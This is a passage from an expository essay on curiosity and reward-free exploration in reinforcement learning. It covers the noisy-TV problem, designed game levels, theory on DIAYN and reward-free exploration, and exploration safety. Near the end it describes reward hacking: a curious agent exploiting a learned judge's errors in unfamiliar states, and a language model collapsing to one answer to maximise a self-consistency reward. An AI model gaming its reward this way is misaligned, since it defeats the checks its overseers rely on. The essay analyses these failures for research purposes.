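| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
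| ETD (distance in time from earlier states) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted randomness | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

With noise added, inverse-dynamics features went from nearly the best result to the worst. Learning progress lost the least coverage, but it beat disagreement by only 6 points in the noisy version, and its results varied by about 15. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better. The reward from disagreement fades as the agent watches a television, but the agent may waste a lot of time there first.

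Rewarding learning progress also has a drawback, because some things are hard to predict until the model has had a lot of practice, and an agent that sees no early improvement has no reason to continue.

Another option is to base the reward on features that help predict the more distant future, as Mohamed and colleagues do. If a screen shows fresh noise at every step, the current noise doesn't help predict what comes later, so the features don't need to represent it. Their agent still covered every state in a 256 × 256 grid world with a noisy region. They left tests with images and partial views of the environment to future work.

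A television that stays on one channel until someone presses a button could be harder for this method, because the current channel helps predict the next few moments. The ideal version of Mohamed and colleagues' reward adds an entropy term to a familiarity term. If the television has ten equally common channels, pressing the button earns log 10 + log 0.1 = 0, while leaving it alone earns 0 + log 0.1 = −2.3. By this calculation the agent should keep pressing, though real networks may behave differently.

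Some recent tests of learning progress are deliberately simple. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, while cells in the other half show new random patterns, so it is clear in advance which half is worth studying. Some experiments in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) leave out navigation and measure which image-classification tasks a learner chooses to practise. The hardest task groups four visually distinct kinds of image under each label, so the learner essentially has to memorise them.

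Solving the noise problem isn't enough. A television that plays the same 10,000 pictures in the same order is completely learnable, but an agent could make progress on it for a long time without learning anything it will need later. People may have a similar weakness. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) treats learning progress as the source of interest in art, music and science, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports that people seem motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself.

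### Did game designers help?

Burda and colleagues attribute their success in games to designers putting new things to see where the player makes progress. Xu (2017) had already made a similar argument, without experiments, in *Experience enrichment based task independent reward model*. Xu argued that a purely curious agent should learn to play certain games without knowing the score or when the game begins and ends, because it has to finish a level to see the next one. Xu also pointed out that the score on the screen changes as the player advances, so the score itself can be a small source of novelty if that part of the screen is in the agent's input.

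One reason to expect designers to do this is a theory, described in *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015), that a game is fun if the player can learn it but it isn't trivial. A designer who follows this theory builds an environment that suits curious players and may also suit curious programs.

If the explanation is right, curiosity should be less useful in environments that nobody designed for a player. A warehouse robot whose job is to repeat the same delivery would see more new things by pulling boxes off the shelves.

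The existing evidence fits this prediction only loosely:

- Even among Atari games, curious agents sometimes scored worse than random ones, so the match between novelty and score is far from complete. In Bank Heist, the match was an accident. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues removed the attraction to randomness, the car visited more of the maze but scored poorly.
- *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that adding an exploration bonus to the game score typically hurt performance on the easier games. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as simply taking a random action now and then. If seeking novelty nearly always led to points, the bonuses should have done better.
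- The simulated robots in URLB have no levels or scenery to guide them, and with exact states Laskin and colleagues found little benefit from most kinds of pretraining. But robots differ from games in many other ways, including how hard they are to control.
- Minecraft generates its landscape automatically, so novelty there does not lie along a designed route. Even so, in the wood-chopping task that Matusch and colleagues studied, an RND agent with no task reward came out ahead of the other agents on both task reward and similarity to human play. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although it is a single task in a game that people still designed to be interesting.

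Matusch and colleagues found that intrinsic measures correlate with human-like play, but this cannot settle the question because all four of their environments are games made for people. A more direct test would keep a game's rules and score but move the new scenery away from the route to the goal. If the explanation is right, curious agents should follow the scenery and score lower.

### What practice without a reward can guarantee

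Two mathematical results, from 2020 and 2021, seem to give opposite answers about how well an agent can prepare for a reward it doesn't know, even when there is no noise and designers give no help.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies methods such as DIAYN, which learn skills by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. The paper describes each policy by its state occupancy. For example, suppose an agent can divide its time between three rooms in the four ways shown below, or in any mixture of them.

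| Policy | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Favour B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Favour C | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Avoid C | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills. Maximising it puts every chosen skill equally far from that average and leaves out any policy that is closer.

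If the agent learns the first three policies and uses them equally often, it spends an average of a third of its time in each room. Each of the three is 0.148 away from this average, while the policy that avoids room C is only 0.098 away, so the method leaves that policy out. If a designer later gives a reward of −1 for each step in room C, the omitted policy would lose 0.14 per step, while the best learned skill would lose 0.20.

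Every skill learned this way is the best policy for some reward, but apart from special cases with exact ties, there can be at most as many distinct skills as states. Giving the network more skill inputs than that only produces duplicates. The number of policies that are best for some reward can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies.

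The same skills can still be a good starting point. The agent picks a skill at random according to the learned probabilities and follows it, so its occupancy matches the average. In the example, no policy is more than 0.148 away from that average. If the agent started from "Favour A" instead, "Favour C" would be 0.439 away. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average is the best start for the least favourable reward when the penalty for learning a task includes the distance the agent has to move from its start.

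This guarantee assumes an idealised learner that can adjust its occupancy directly. A real agent adjusts the weights of a network and must learn by trial and error how this changes which states it visits. The proof also does not cover METRA, which does not maximise mutual information.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more encouraging conclusion for environments with a finite number of states and episodes of fixed length. Their method works like this:

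1. For every state and every time step, train policies with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. On arrival, choose the next action at random, so that the data includes all of them.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of every transition.
4. When somebody provides a reward, calculate a policy from these estimates.

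After enough exploration, the agent can compute a nearly optimal policy for any number of reward functions without collecting more data. This holds even if an adversary chooses each reward function after seeing the results for earlier ones.

Preparing for unknown rewards requires more exploration than learning with a single known reward. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states instead of in proportion to it, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. With 100 states, ignoring constants and the effect of episode length, preparing for every reward takes very roughly 100 times as many episodes as learning one task, so it starts to save episodes after about 100 tasks.

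*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later reduced the amount of exploration needed for long episodes. But a video game has far too many states for any method that must visit them one by one. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the approach to environments with a simple linear structure, where the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. These results don't provide a comparable guarantee for a neural network that learns from images.

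The two results are compatible because the agents keep different things. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent keeps a small set of learned skills, which cannot include the right policy for every reward. Jin and colleagues' agent keeps data about the environment and works out the policy later. In a small environment with 10 states and 4 actions, it needs to estimate what follows from 40 combinations of state and action (or 40 per time step, if the rules change during an episode). Good estimates are enough to evaluate all of the million or so policies for any reward.

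### What people want avoided

Neither result limits what the agent does while exploring. Suppose one owner wants a robot to keep a stack of plates intact, and another wants it to smash them for recycling. A generic reward depends only on the robot's experience, so the robot gets the same reward for the same behaviour with either owner. Whatever it learns to do with the plates will be wrong for one of them. Broken plates also scatter unpredictably, so a reward for prediction error may well favour smashing them.

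Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without a task reward may develop behaviour "not aligned with human intent", and that more capable robots could damage themselves or their surroundings. The humanoid that jumped over the wall of its maze is a harmless example. Its designers counted the jump as a success because they valued coverage, but it would have been a failure if the wall had been there to keep the humanoid in.

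A reward that arrives later can train the agent to stop breaking plates, but the plates it has already broken stay broken. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires the agent to visit every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, including any that people would want it to avoid. Their algorithm can do this because each episode starts afresh.

An agent that explores without a reward function can ignore states that are very hard to reach, because each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so a rare event makes little difference to the expected total. With 100 states, episodes of 10 steps and an allowed loss of 0.1, it can ignore states it has less than about a 5 in a million chance of reaching. This fails if one of those states is a disaster 10,000 times as bad as any ordinary reward is good. To fit the disaster into the allowed range, the ordinary rewards must shrink by a factor of 10,000,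 and so must the allowed loss. The agent then needs 100 million times as many episodes, because the number grows with the square of that factor.

The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states a more hopeful result, that exploring safely need not take much more data. But somebody still has to define what is safe, and novelty cannot provide that definition.

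Much of the recent work on robots already adds some human guidance. The lightest form is to limit what the curiosity reward applies to, as Mohamed and colleagues did in one set of experiments by applying theirs only to the position of the robot's torso, or of the cube that the arm could move. The posture rewards, safety penalties and human recordings in the 2025 robot studies added more guidance, which made the behaviour more useful or safer but the training less generic.

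Writing such rules by hand for every hazard brings back the problem that generic rewards were meant to solve. An alternative is to train a judge on people's choices between pairs of recordings, or to use a large pretrained model to assess whether a behaviour looks acceptable. The agent's behaviour then depends on how it combines this judgement with curiosity. For example, if toppling a shelf earns a curiosity reward of 0.8 and opening a drawer earns 0.3, a judge that subtracts 0.4 for the shelf and nothing for the drawer still leaves toppling the shelf with the higher reward, 0.4 to 0.3. If the agent instead multiplies curiosity by the judge's estimated probability that people would approve, such as 0.05 for the shelf and 0.95 for the drawer, opening the drawer has the higher reward, 0.285 to 0.04.

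Multiplying the curiosity reward by the judge's output works only when the judge is right. Curiosity leads the agent towards unfamiliar situations, and many of these will be unlike anything the judge was trained on. If the judge wrongly approves one, the agent receives the full curiosity reward for going there. Where harm would be irreversible, a fixed limit on what the robot can physically do is safer than a learned judgement.

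A language model can also be trained with rewards based on its own confidence, or on whether its answer is the most common among its attempts. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. The most common answer is usually correct, so rewarding it improves accuracy without an answer key. On another question, the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, and the same training makes it more consistently wrong. The reward is highest when all the attempts agree, so a model that answers "7" to every question would get the maximum. The reward would keep rising as the model collapsed to that one answer, and only testing it on questions with known answers would reveal the problem.
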